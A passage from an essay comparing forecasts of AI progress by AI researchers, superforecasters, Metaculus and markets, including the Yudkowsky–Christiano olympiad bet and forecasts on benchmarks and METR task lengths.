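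We can't tell how much the researchers' and Metaculus forecasts differ because of their definitions and how much because of who is forecasting, because we lack a survey that asks AI researchers the Metaculus question or a Metaculus question that uses the researchers' definition.

### How much depends on who answers

We can compare experts and superforecasters when they answer the same question, and neither group reliably gives later dates. In 2022, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. In 2026, their date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. The questions and many of the participants changed between 2022 and 2026, so the reversal doesn't show that superforecasters changed their minds.

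Opinions also vary widely within each group. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's stated uncertainty about her own answer. They also found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions made by the heads of AI companies.

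In all three of the AI Impacts surveys up to 2023, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America. Inviting a different mix of experts can therefore change a survey's headline date.

Self-selection may account for some of the early dates on Metaculus, but existing data can't isolate its effect, because the site's forecasters aren't a random sample of any group.

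### Do incentives matter?

There is little evidence that incentives explain these dates, although the usual reason for preferring markets is that researchers answering a survey gain nothing by being right. The 2022 tournament was designed to reward accuracy and persuasive reasoning, but this evidently didn't bring its participants' dates, 2046 and 2060, anywhere near 2030. AI Impacts' respondents, who had no reward for accuracy, also gave 2060 that year.

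Incentives on forecasting platforms and exchanges are also weak for dates as distant as the 2040s. Isolating the effect of incentives would require asking everyone the same question and paying a random half of the respondents for accuracy, but for such dates the payment would come so late that it might make no difference.

Incentives probably matter most on questions that will settle soon, which are also the only ones that allow a comparison of records.

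### The olympiad forecast

The best-known settled case is a disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. In late 2021 they debated at length in writing whether AI would improve steadily, as Christiano expected, or in sudden jumps. They had trouble finding a near-term event for which their views implied different odds, but eventually chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students.

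Christiano set out the terms in a February 2022 LessWrong post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They staked their reputations, not money. A money bet with a break-even probability of 12% would have suited both, and Yudkowsky would have risked $12 to win $88.

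In July 2024, an AI from Google DeepMind scored one point short of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this outcome the higher probability.

In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and its experts put it at 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

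| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | When |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Above 16% | 2021–22 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 2022 |
| Christiano | Below 8% | 2021–22 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% | 2022 |

None of the four committed to saying that gold was likely. Yudkowsky gave it at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had considered the two men equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on questions like this. If no AI had won gold, we would have learned much less. The comparison would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, because both had said that this was the likely result.

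Two to one is still weak evidence about their larger disagreement. Gold in 2025 followed a near miss in 2024, so progress looks fairly steady, and Christiano could be wrong about the date but right that progress is gradual. He had also given only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem on the exam, and both 2025 models failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest.

The superforecasters were further off. They gave the event a 2.3% chance, or about 1 in 43. The experts gave it 8.6%, almost four times as high, though that was not a good forecast either.

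Comparing these figures with a market price from 2025 would be unfair because the tournament's forecasts date from 2022. By 2025, it was public knowledge that an AI had missed gold by one point the previous summer. A trader who bought Yes early that year may have had three more years of news than a superforecaster, but no more insight. A fair comparison between markets and experts needs prices and forecasts from the same week.

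### Benchmarks and the median expert

As with the olympiad, both experts and superforecasters in the tournament underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks: MATH and MMLU, which were both in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, and QuALITY, which tests reading of long passages. The experts did better on all three. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that they had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that AI reached by mid-2025, while superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%.

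These four results aren't independent evidence, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve in general was likely to be wrong about all of them. Still, they suggest that general forecasting skill, which superforecasters have by definition, helped less on these questions than knowledge of AI.

By 2026, superforecasters no longer predicted slower AI progress than experts did. The Institute asked its panel to forecast a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests how long a software task AI can complete, based on the time the task takes a human. When the survey began, the record was 1.5 hours for tasks on which AI succeeds 80% of the time. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

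On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for December. The record had doubled in under three weeks while the survey was open, and for the experts' forecast to be right, it would have to rise by only about 10% more in the nearly eight months left. For an eight-hour task, superforecasters predicted 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037.

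In another post in 2026, the Institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress. This admission is credible because the Institute has good reason to want its experts to look accurate.

The experts' date for AGI would not necessarily move earlier by the same proportion. Barnett conceded his bet on benchmarks without adopting short timelines, and an expert who raises her forecast of next year's scores might likewise keep her AGI date because she now thinks the scores matter less than she had thought.

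### Researchers have also been too early

Eighteen of the tasks in the 2016 AI Impacts survey appeared again in the later ones, and for fifteen of them the researchers' dates had moved later. This suggests that the 2016 respondents had expected some of these tasks too soon. Part of the shift is the same drift over time that appears in the Metaculus dates, and the respondents had changed too. But the shift is still hard to reconcile with the idea that AI researchers always underestimate progress in their own field.

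The researchers' full record is difficult to score because nobody is responsible for settling survey questions. In 2023 they gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and the same for fine-tuning a language model without help. Current AI agents can very probably do both. But the survey counts a task as feasible if one of the best-equipped labs could do it within a year of deciding to try, and nobody has ruled on when either task met that standard. AI Impacts keeps asking about old tasks whether or not its staff think AI can already do them.

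Exchanges and platforms do settle their questions, but the AGI questions settled so far have been easy. Polymarket traders and Metaculus forecasters correctly expected no announcement of AGI in 2025, as almost any AI researcher would have. AI experts have a better record so far than superforecasters on the technical questions of 2022, but that is no good reason to rank either group above or below the markets.
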